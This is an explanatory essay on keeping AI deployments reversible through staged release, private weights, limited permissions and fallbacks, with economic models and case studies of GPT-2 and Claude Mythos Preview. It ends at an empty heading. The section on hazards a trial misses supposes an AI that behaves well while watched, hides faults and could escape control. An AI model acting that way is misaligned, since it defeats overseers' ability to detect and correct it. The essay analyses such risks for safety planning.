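# Keeping AI deployments reversible: staged release, recall, limited permissions and fallbacks

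## What it means for an AI deployment to be reversible

The reversibility of an AI deployment is how fully and quickly people can undo a decision to put an AI model into use, and its effects, and how much money and effort that takes. Reversibility differs from safety, since a developer can release a harmless model in a way that nobody could ever take back, or a dangerous one in a way that lets engineers switch it off within the hour.

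Before a release, the people responsible can ask what they could take back if the model proved harmful, who would have to do it, how quickly they could act, and what would remain. These questions need answers even after careful testing, because testing misses things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's results in pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict its usefulness or risks in the real world. Risks can also grow after release. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) pointed out in *Deployment Corrections* that researchers keep finding ways to get more out of a model already on the market, for instance by connecting it to external tools, and that the developer's earlier tests may not have covered the result.

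### Weights, hosted models and agents

Current AI models consist mostly of numbers called weights, which set the strength of the connections between simple processing units in a network. Developers train the network on large amounts of data, using an algorithm that adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the resulting model is a set of files, and any copy works as well as the original. Anyone who has the files and enough computing power can run the model.

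Many developers offer hosted-only access, in which users send requests to a model on servers that the developer controls and receive its replies but never its weights. Other developers publish open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. This choice matters for powerful systems as well as small ones, because open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

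When a model only writes text, it is left to a reader to act on it. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as by editing files, running code or sending messages. Its permissions are the tools, data and accounts that its operators let it use. Bengio and colleagues regard this ability to act as the one important difference between agents and earlier generative models. The ability to act also leaves people less time to step in before a failure does harm.

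### Four layers

Suppose a dental practice uses a hosted model to answer patients' messages and book appointments, and the developer discovers that the model has been recommending unsafe doses of painkillers.

Access, the layer most people think of first, is whether the developer can switch the model off. In this case it can. By noon its engineers have gone back to last month's version (a rollback), and the chat window on the practice's website runs on that instead. Copies depend on who holds the weights. If the practice had downloaded an open-weight model onto its own computer, the chat window would keep running the faulty model until somebody at the practice replaced the files, however widely the developer publicised the fault. Effects are what the model has already done. Some patients have read the advice and taken the tablets. Reliance concerns who can no longer work without the model.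 The practice let its receptionist go last year, and neither dentist knows how to run the diary.

Who can reverse a deployment depends on what needs reversing. The developer can withdraw access to the model, but removing downloaded copies depends on every person who downloaded the weights. Only someone with authority over the thing that changed can reverse the model's effects, and there may be no such person. Only the practice itself can rebuild its ability to work without the model, which may take months.

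A deployment can be reversible in some respects but not others. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its language model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been available long enough to gather significant downstream dependencies. Access and reliance were easy to reverse, but the withdrawals could not undo any effect on people who had already read the output. A single agent's work can also be only partly reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that users can redirect in mid-task, distinguishes the agent's context (the information and beliefs it has accumulated) from the changes it has made to the outside world. An operator can always roll back the context by cutting it short, but how far the outside changes can be reversed depends on the action, and they are only partly reversible.

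An effect described as "undone" may not have been fully reversed. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: the earlier state was recorded in full, whoever is undoing the change already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. A good audit log may meet only the first condition. Deleting a public message fails the third because its readers still know what it said. Where exact restoration is impossible, people may still compensate, for instance with a refund, though the harm may well occur before the refund arrives.

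Copies are the hardest layer to reverse. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe open release as one-way, because a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but nobody can close an open model afterwards. This concession is somewhat more credible because Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, publishes open models itself. Taking the files off a hosting site does not help much once people have stored them locally or uploaded them elsewhere. The host of a closed model can fix it for everyone at once, whereas a fix to an open model reaches only the downstream users who choose to install it. Tse and colleagues add that running and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so at the frontier they expect the danger of deliberate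 misuse to lie mainly with well-resourced groups. This limits who could use the copies for harm, but it does not make the release any easier to reverse.

Layers can also conflict. A dental practice that runs its own copy of a model can keep using it after the developer recalls it (withdraws it from people who already use it). This defeats the recall but protects the practice from losing the model. Tse and colleagues list offline use and less dependence on any single point of failure among the benefits of openness.

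### Five choices that protect them

Developers and their customers can keep a deployment reversible in five main ways, all of which work best when settled before anything goes wrong.

Staged release means widening access in steps and deciding at each step whether to continue, hold or retreat. It mainly helps keep a model's effects and people's reliance on it reversible. While only a few hundred people use a model, its mistakes affect few people and few businesses have reorganized around it. Bengio and colleagues propose a similar approach for studying a model's effects on mental health, with a cautious, graduated rollout like that of a clinical trial. Staged release helps less with recalling copies of a model. A developer that plans to publish weights can still learn from a small group of testers first, but it can't take the weights back once it publishes them.

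Keeping a model's weights private lets its developer control copies of it and shut off access, since an off switch is of little use if other people are running the model themselves. This is the first recommendation that O'Brien and colleagues make to developers. The weights also need to be guarded, because theft or a leak would have much the same result as publishing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

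Limited permissions prevent effects that would be hard to undo. An agent that can read the appointment diary but cannot send messages will never send a wrong one. Security engineers call the principle of giving a person or program no more access than the task requires "least privilege". Bengio and colleagues include it, along with interruptibility, among ten principles for managing agents.

Keeping AI models out of critical systems prevents reliance where it would be most dangerous and avoids the worst effects. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers write usage policies against high-stakes applications, meaning those where the model's failure or removal could cause significant harm. Removal belongs in that definition because a model can work perfectly in a hospital and still create a hazard if the hospital could not cope with losing it.

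A maintained fallback is another model, system or human procedure kept ready to take over from an AI, and it protects people who have decided to rely on one. Keeping it ready takes regular practice. For example, a receptionist who last used the appointment diary two years ago is not ready to take over. For safety-critical customers, O'Brien and colleagues list several fallbacks: restricting the model to an approved list of users, returning to a previous model, or handing the work to conventional software or human operators. They also warn that in some areas, such as the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, a fallback may be a poorer choice than limiting AI involvement in the first place.

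### Preparation and improvisation

O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds of response still open to a developer after a model is released: blocking particular users, capping the number of requests, removing features or capabilities, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. Each relies on something the developer arranged earlier. Blocking a user requires that the user's requests pass through servers the developer controls, which is why they leave open-source models out of their scheme and call the restrictions "largely unenforceable" there. Forbidding a use requires knowing who the customers are. Shutting a model down without injuring anyone requires fallbacks, contracts that permit the interruption, and a person with the authority to order it.

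In one of their invented scenarios, Company C hosts a strong model behind careful filters. Then the weights of another company's model leak, and people use that model to write attacks that get past Company C's filters faster than its staff can patch them. Company C considers keeping the service open for a short list of trusted customers, but concludes that the attackers could break into those accounts and withdraws the model completely. Safety-critical customers move to less capable systems or to human operators. The withdrawal goes tolerably well because Company C had kept its own weights and had somewhere to send its customers. But Company C had to respond because another company lost control of its model, and Company C could do nothing about that.

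Reversing what an agent has done depends even more on preparation. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory over long periods, identifies rollback as the rarest capability in the field. It explains that nobody can find what needs repair unless the system recorded, as it acted, which decisions and side effects followed from which piece of stored information. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that modify themselves, recommends that operators treat rollback as a tested recovery procedure rather than an informal instruction to restore an old prompt, and that, before enabling an update, they identify the side effects they cannot reverse.

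Staff will still need to improvise. O'Brien and colleagues expect any list of foreseen dangers to have gaps, and they want staff to be able to act even when no threshold has triggered. But staff can improvise only with the tools they have, and withdrawing a model gets harder with time. The researchers expected dependence on a model to worsen as more people adopt it and put it to more sensitive uses, and they worried that companies would grow less willing to pull models that many products rely on. Competition adds to this reluctance, since a company that withdraws a product on a suspicion may lose customers to one that does not.

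### Collingridge's dilemma

The difficulty is older than AI. David Collingridge gave it its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and Croy (1996) lays out the reasoning in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change it. They seldom have both the knowledge and the ability at once. While a technology is young, they could change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify the trouble. By the time the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow". Collingridge gave the example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but no one could have foreseen the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Later generations could see these problems but found change very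 hard.

Late in a technology's development, the obstacle to changing it is entrenchment, meaning that a whole society has come to rely on it. People adapt other technologies to it, so changing it means changing many others too.

Policymakers now face a version of this with AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evidence dilemma". Acting early risks ineffective or even harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves societies exposed. The report estimates that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI, which suggests that the period when AI is easy to change may be short.

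According to Croy, most attempts to escape the dilemma had tried to improve prediction, which Collingridge thought hopeless. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that people's decisions are always fallible, and that with a new technology people cannot even list all the possible outcomes. He therefore advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. He called a decision corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake costs little, and they can remove that cost quickly and cheaply. He considered this equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open. Genus and Stirling draw out some practical consequences in their 2018 article *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Where nobody knows what a remedy would cost, Collingridge favoured options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes less money. He also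 preferred many small units to a few large ones, and distrusted projects with long lead times, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure, a description that fits the largest AI data centres fairly well.

By this standard, a small staged release of a hosted model is highly corrigible. Publishing the weights of a powerful model is much less so, because people might discover the mistake on the first day and still be unable to recall the weights.

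Croy was sympathetic to the argument but found a flaw in it. Corrigibility is expensive, as Collingridge himself said. Someone must pay for monitoring and flexibility, but in the early days of a technology, when the advice is supposed to apply, nobody can estimate how much harm errors will do. They may turn out to be rare or trivial. When a problem is urgent, a faster and less flexible path may be reasonable. Advising people to "keep options open" doesn't help either, because every decision closes some options and opens others, and choosing which to keep takes the foresight that Collingridge ruled out.

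The objection is strong when a developer is deciding how much reversibility to aim for, but weaker when the developer is judging how reversible a deployment is. Without forecasting harm, a developer can know who will hold the weights, which accounts an agent can reach, and whether a customer still employs people who can do the work by hand. Collingridge similarly replied that one can judge flexibility from the system itself, without predicting how it will fare in the world. But how much speed, revenue or usefulness a developer should give up for reversibility depends on how bad the mistakes might be. It therefore also depends on the option value of waiting (the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known) and on whether anyone could still correct a first grave mistake with a very capable system.

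Croy answered that foresight is a matter of degree. People in 1990 could forecast the consequences of the electric car much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the car, because they had eighty years of experience with cars. AI developers have far less experience, but they have some past releases, withdrawals and accidents to learn from, enough to estimate a deployment's consequences at least roughly.

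## What an undoable decision is worth, and what it costs

If Croy is right that it costs money to keep a decision undoable, meaning that people can still undo it, developers need a way to tell how much that is worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974) gave economists one in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, which considers whether to develop a stretch of wilderness. A planner who waits can still develop the land later, but once she develops it she can never get the wilderness back. If she also expects to learn in the meantime how much the wilderness is worth to people, it would be a mistake to compare the two choices on today's best guesses alone, because waiting lets her decide with that information.

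This advantage is the option value of waiting. Arrow and Fisher derived it for a planner who cares only about average payoffs, so it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. It does require that the planner can expect to learn something, because otherwise waiting only postpones the same decision. Henry (1974) developed the idea in the same year as Arrow and Fisher, in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, and in a companion article he called the resulting tilt towards caution the "irreversibility effect".

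The effect holds for all-or-nothing choices but can fail when the planner decides how much to develop. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, including whenever information becomes more valuable as the planner keeps more flexibility. Caution can also be irreversible, since cutting pollution early may mean spending money that can't be recovered on equipment that turns out to be unnecessary.

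### A release with numbers

Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 0.9 probability of being safe. Full release would earn 10 in each of two periods if the model is safe and lose 200 in total if it is harmful. The expected value of full release is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 = −2. If the only choices were full release and no release, the developer should shelve the model, even though it is probably safe.

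The developer can also start with a pilot for a small group of users, which earns 2 if the model is safe and loses 5 if it is harmful. In the second period the developer releases the model fully, for a gain of 10 or a loss of 200, unless the pilot has revealed the harm. A pilot reveals a harmful model with probability *d*. A safe model earns 12 over the two periods, which adds 10.8 to the expected value. A harmful one loses 5 in the pilot, which subtracts 0.5, and another 200 if the pilot misses the harm, which subtracts 20(1 − *d*). The plan is therefore worth 10.3 − 20(1 − *d*), which is better than not releasing only if *d* is above about 0.49.

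| Chance that the pilot reveals a harmful model (*d*) | Value of a pilot followed by full release | Risk that the model is harmful after a pilot finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 6.3 | 2.2% |
| 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.3% |
| 0.49 | 0.1 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 | −5.7 | 8.2% |
| 0 | −9.7 | 10% |

The developer can also stop after the pilot, which is worth 1.3 on its own. Continuing to full release is worthwhile only if the remaining risk is below about 4.8%, which requires a *d* of at least 0.55. When *d* is between 0.49 and 0.55, the plan is still better than doing nothing, but only because of the pilot's own value. With a perfect pilot the plan is worth 10.3, and the 9 beyond the pilot's own 1.3 is the option value.

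The size of the loss matters as much as *d*. If the developer could roll back a harmful release quickly and lose only 30, releasing at once would be worth 15, more than any pilot. Even a perfect pilot is worth running only if the loss from full release exceeds 77. Developers therefore need an effective pilot more when a full release is harder to undo.

### When slow adoption is best

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Society initially puts the probability of a disaster at μ, and if one is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ per year. Each sector that switched then has a probability η of being stuck with the new technology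 and its damage; otherwise it can go back to the old one. Their example of lock-in is language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

A planner should move a sector to the new technology when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (loss from being stuck).

The loss includes the future output the sector would have had from the old technology, plus any damage in excess of the new technology's output. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the estimated probability that one is coming, because it would probably have happened by then. The planner should therefore start with the sectors where the new technology could do the least damage, and speed up adoption as μ falls.

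In an example from Acemoglu and Lensman, a new technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back to the old one, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows at 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

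In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly, partly because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a few years' delay matters less. If a sector's damage would be three times its output, being stuck with the technology would cost it about 190 times its present annual output at the lower growth rate and about 1,050 times at the higher one. Much of that jump occurs because 3.8% is so close to the model's 4% discount rate, so I would not rely on the 60-year figure. When damages are small enough that the new technology would still produce more than it destroys, faster growth calls for faster adoption instead.

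Reversibility enters the formula through η, the chance that a sector cannot switch back. If every sector could switch back, the right-hand side would be zero, and the planner should adopt the new technology as soon as it became the more productive one. If the chance of being stuck were one in ten instead of one in two, the formula would give full adoption at the lower growth rate after a little over 20 years instead of about 40.

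Private firms adopt the technology faster than the planner would because they bear only part of the damage. A tax could correct this if regulators knew the likely damage in each sector. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a cruder rule that lets low-damage sectors choose whether to adopt the technology and bars the others until a set date. This resembles a temporary ban on AI in critical systems.

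### Learning by using

That model assumes people learn of the danger as time passes, however few of them use the technology. The economist Joshua Gans showed how much depends on this assumption. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) calls it "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which the chance of spotting a harm rises with the scale of use.

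The case for adopting AI quickly is much stronger if people can reverse adoption and harm can be discovered only through use. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, does damage of 4 per period if it is harmful, and has a 30% chance of being harmful. The first period has an expected value of −0.2. In Gans's model, full adoption reveals whether the AI is harmful, so society keeps it in the second period only if it is safe, which gives that period an expected value of 0.7. Adopting at once is therefore worth 0.5 overall, before discounting, despite the expected loss in the first period.

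When nobody can reverse adoption, an optimistic planner, who expects a gain from the start, should adopt more slowly, much as in the earlier model. A pessimistic planner, who would otherwise adopt nothing, may do better to adopt a little, because without any adoption the harm would stay unknown.

Gans argues persuasively that laboratories can measure the direct effects of an AI system but may not show how people change their behaviour once everyone uses it. He notes that a social media algorithm might look harmless in the short term and still have broader effects after deployment. But his model favours fast adoption because it assumes that full use reveals every harm with certainty and, in the reversible case, that backing out causes no loss. He also concentrates on harms with precedents, such as job losses and misinformation, and largely sets catastrophe aside. A developer facing the loss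 of 200 in the example above can't dismiss it as an acceptable way to learn.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. Scaling up a technology reveals some dangers, and time reveals others, including side effects that appear only after it has been in use for a while. Since scale can only rise in their model, holding back has option value. For a regulator facing a firm that knows more than it does and is more willing to take risks, they recommend a cap on scale that the regulator resets each period as evidence comes in, with no penalty for a firm that goes more slowly. They prove that no other rule has a better worst case across the ways the firm might learn and the preferences it might have. Among rules with that guarantee, the cap is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. In effect, this is staged release with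 a regulator deciding the stages. However, the model contains only one firm, so it can't show how the cap would work in a race, and they leave open who should set the cap and how to enforce it.

Businesses that buy AI face a similar choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company that can wait, run a pilot or deploy fully. If the company expects much better AI models soon, full deployment today becomes less attractive relative to waiting or piloting, particularly when its systems are hard to replace and it would learn skills from a pilot that carry over. A company that can easily switch to later models has less reason to wait.

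### The first critical try

All of these calculations assume that somebody will survive a bad outcome and learn from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this may not be true for the most powerful AI. His *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities that match or exceed those of humans. He attributes most of the danger to the need to get things right on the "first critical try".

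Yudkowsky argues that people can experiment with weak systems because they would survive the failures. At some level of capability, a system with the wrong goals could kill everyone, after which "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors". The methods for making AI safe must therefore work the first time at that level, although people have only tried them on weaker systems. He expects that people would solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he also sees a time limit, because he expects five more groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first.

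In the pilot example, the loss might be 20,000 instead of 200. A pilot followed by full release would then beat doing nothing only if the pilot caught a harmful model at least about 99.5% of the time. If the loss has no upper limit, the pilot would have to catch a harmful model every time.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that critical tries are common. Sipping from a new bottle of water is one, since it might contain a deadly poison, but that is too unlikely to worry anyone. A critical try is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely. People also get some difficult things, such as the moon landing, right the first time by practising in lower-stakes conditions that are similar enough to the real ones.

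Carlsmith places the critical try at the first point where an AI or group of AIs could disempower humanity if it tried. He thinks people could avoid ever reaching that point with any single AI by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop it. He is less hopeful about groups of AIs, since people may need some powerful AIs to restrain others.

Reversible steps can turn one such try into many, each with a failure that people would survive. Suppose that one stage of a release would reveal a harmful model with probability 0.4, which in the example above is too low to justify going on to full release. If three stages each had an independent 0.4 chance of revealing the harm, they would all miss it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. Together they would have a *d* of 0.78, which is high enough, though the extra stages would take time. Spacing out failures also helps. Carlsmith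 notes that if two AIs escape human control six months apart instead of a few days apart, people have more time to deal with the first before the second.

### Hazards that a trial misses

This multiplication works only if each stage gives a fresh chance to catch the hazard. Yudkowsky expects many of the worst problems to appear only at high levels of capability. An AI might also behave well because it knows that its developers are watching, and it may have no realistic chance to replace them until it is already dangerous. The third stage would then miss the hazard for the same reason as the first, and *d* would stay low however many stages there were. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that developers must make an AI safe "Before" it could kill them, and that the result must hold "After",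 in conditions where they could never thoroughly test it.

A trial that can't reveal the relevant hazard may be worse than no trial, because it encourages people to go ahead. A developer who believes *d* is 0.8 expects the pilot plan to be worth 6.3. If *d* is really 0.1, the plan is worth −7.7, compared with −2 for releasing the model at once.

Some critics think this draws the line between before and after too sharply. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* calls the book's view "binary" and says reality is much more continuous. A review in the law and national security publication Lawfare says the book leaves open what happens before the first superhuman AI. Several years with near-human systems would allow many trials in conditions close to the ones that matter. One reader, commenting on MIRI's essay *The Problem*, guessed that such a three-year window would make an AI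 takeover about a third as likely.

Gradual progress helps with hazards that grow gradually. It probably helps less with deliberate concealment, since a system that can hide a fault at one stage is likely to be better at hiding it at the next. So a pilot's *d* depends on the hazard. A pilot with a few hundred dental patients would probably expose bad advice about painkillers, but it would reveal nothing about an effect that appears only with millions of users, and perhaps nothing about an AI that is waiting for a better opportunity. Evidence from staged releases is mostly about hazards like the bad advice, which a small pilot can expose.

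Developers could wait to do their most careful work until models are strong enough to show more of these problems. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines a version of this choice, in which a developer decides when to pause for safety research. Stronger models may make research more productive, and knowledge gained later has less time to go out of date. But a late pause leaves the earlier stages less protected and can itself be too hazardous. In one calculation, even tripling research productivity did not change the best time to start. Waiting is worthwhile only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge would also have gone out of date.

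### What caution costs

Even a perfect pilot delays the benefits of a safe model. In the example, a safe model earns 12 instead of 20, so the expected loss from delay is 7.2. In practice, users bear much of this loss. Gans emphasises that there is already good evidence of AI's benefits, especially for less experienced workers, whereas many of the feared harms are uncertain. He adds that the prospect of regulation can discourage innovation, citing a study that found patenting on implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability law became possible.

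A developer that waits also controls only its own release. If a rival is going to release an equally risky model anyway, the first developer's pilot prevents little of the harm and may lose it customers. Yudkowsky concludes that even if every powerful developer held back, this would only postpone the danger, unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped worldwide. A delay is still useful if people learn during it. A cautious developer may also learn from the rival's release, though by then the rival's users have borne the risk.

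Trials can also raise false alarms. Suppose the pilot flags a safe model as harmful with probability *f*, and the developer then gives up the second-period release, worth 10. This lowers the developer's expected payoff by 9*f*. Stricter tests usually catch more harmful models but also reject more safe ones. In the example, one extra percentage point of detection raises the expected payoff by 0.2, while one extra point of false alarms reduces it by 0.09, so the developer should accept up to about two extra points of false alarms for each extra point of detection. With a loss of 20,000, that limit rises to more than 200.

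A false alarm before release is usually reversible, because the developer can still release the model once somebody shows the alarm was mistaken. A false alarm after release does more harm, because the developer has to take the model away from people who may already depend on it.

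## Releasing in stages: GPT-2, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

A developer can release a model in several steps rather than rely on one pilot. At each step, its staff decide who gets access, what to watch for, and what finding would stop the next step. They also need to know whether they could go back a step. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists staged deployment as a way to control access, along with verifying users and giving some of them more access than others.

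OpenAI staged the release of its language model GPT-2 by size, publishing small versions before large ones. Anthropic staged Claude Mythos Preview by customer, starting with a few dozen organisations. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also staged by ability, withholding the strongest hacking skills from most customers. The choice affects what the developer can learn. A small version may lack the abilities that make the large one dangerous, and trusted customers will show how the model helps well-meaning people but not how others would abuse it.

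Anthropic kept the weights of Claude Mythos Preview private, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-6 Astra, so both companies could reverse a stage of the release. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights at every stage, so it could decide whether to go on to the next stage but could not undo an earlier one.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The model continued any text a user gave it, often for several fluent paragraphs. Researchers usually published such models in full, but OpenAI withheld the largest version because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse and spam. It first published a version about a twelfth of the size, then released the larger versions over nine months.

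| Date in 2019 | Weights in the published version | Size relative to the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August 20 | 774 million | 50% |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | 100% |

Meanwhile OpenAI shared the larger versions with outside research groups and looked for signs of misuse. Its staff and partners described the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the credibility of the model's writing at an average of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to publish the full model.

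A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested four ideologies and found that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on without other evidence. But OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the full model.

The lack of evidence was a weak reason for confidence, because OpenAI could not see what people did with the weights after downloading them, and it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The Cornell scores were better evidence because they measured something about the next version before the public had it.

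Many researchers had objected to the plan from the start. Anima Anandkumar, then head of machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its results harder to reproduce. Others suspected a publicity stunt. Withholding the model became less useful in August, when two recent computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a downloadable model of the same size as the full GPT-2. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

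### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on April 7, 2026. It was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, the programs that use those flaws to break in. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) summarises tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which the model solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking exercises that no model could solve a year earlier. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, although nobody was defending the network.

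Anthropic did not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Nolan (2026) reported that the company was concerned the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Instead, Anthropic set up a programme for defenders, described in *Project Glasswing*. Twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself, could use the model to look for flaws in their own and open-source software, as could more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for this work and gave a further $4 million to groups that secure open-source code.

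The plan was to give defenders a head start. The software developer Willison accepted this reasoning on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The head start would be short, since Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

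Anthropic could easily end a partner's access to the model without recovering any files, because partners reached it through Anthropic's own service or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But the partner would still know about every flaw it had found, including those that nobody had fixed yet.

Anthropic announced the second stage on June 2. By then the first group, about 50 organisations, had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. It extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, once they met its security requirements. Many worked in industries that the first group had covered poorly, such as power, water and healthcare, or maintained code that many others relied on. Anthropic also planned to gradually shift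 its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need very robust safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later, on June 9, it released Claude Fable 5, which AWS (2026) described as the first generally available model of the Mythos class. This was probably possible so soon because Fable 5's filters did not try to tell attackers from defenders. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they redirected certain questions, including those about cybersecurity and biology, to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Such a filter is much easier to build than the one Anthropic had said was missing, but it also sends ordinary defenders' questions to the weaker model.

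Customers who already had Mythos Preview could use Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but without those filters. On June 12, a US government order interrupted access to both models for almost three weeks.

### What early access did for defenders

Thomas Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, used Project Glasswing as a natural experiment. Anthropic's terms bar Chinese-controlled firms from using any of its models, so no Chinese firm could join at any stage. He compared 13 Glasswing firms (the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms, from October 2025 to September 2026. For each firm, he counted the vulnerabilities in its products that were publicly disclosed each month, whether by the firm or by others. He then estimated how much more, proportionally, disclosures grew for the Glasswing firms after they got access than for the Chinese firms over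 the same months.

The difference was 0.784 on a logarithmic scale, so disclosures rose to about 2.2 times the level Mosk would otherwise have expected, an increase of about 36 a month for each firm. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about 2.5 times their expected level. The firms don't seem to have been clearing out old reports. The median time between reserving an official identifier for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that firms credited to their own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32. When Mosk reran the analysis as if the programme had started a year earlier, he found no effect.

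Measured against 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40% and statistically weaker. That comparison ends in May, because some of those firms may have joined in June, so it leaves out the later months, when disclosures rose most. The smaller increase suggests that the doubling partly reflects those months or the choice of Chinese firms, though it does not refute the higher figure.

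Before the programme, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. This share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change significantly relative to the large firms outside China. Mosk attributes the lower share to dilution and calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". For example, if attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 known flaws and defenders disclose another 1,000 that no attacker was using, the share halves but the number of exploited flaws stays the same. His counts show that attacks on these firms did not double, but a smaller rise or fall could have gone unnoticed.

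Mosk does find it encouraging that the extra disclosures did not lead to more exploitation, since every disclosure also tells attackers where to look. If defenders are getting to flaws before attackers do, there should eventually be fewer zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the public knows of them. He expects this to take time, because attackers had developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the programme began.

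The programme also affected independent researchers, whom large software firms pay to report flaws and who did not get the model. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers whom vendors had credited in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. They were as likely to stay active as before. Some of the security benefit may therefore have spread to firms without the model, although part of the decline in reports on Glasswing firms' code may continue an earlier trend. Mosk did not measure changes in the researchers' earnings.

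Mosk counted only disclosed flaws, so he could not tell how many remained or how many partners had found and kept private. He also could not see whether users installed the fixes. Vendors fixed reported flaws about as quickly as before, but his estimates imply only about 470 extra disclosures a month, far fewer than the 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic said its partners had found. The figures are not directly comparable, since Anthropic's covers about 50 organisations and his covers 13 firms, but the gap is large enough to support Anthropic's view that fixing flaws had become the bottleneck.

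### Who else gained, and who did not

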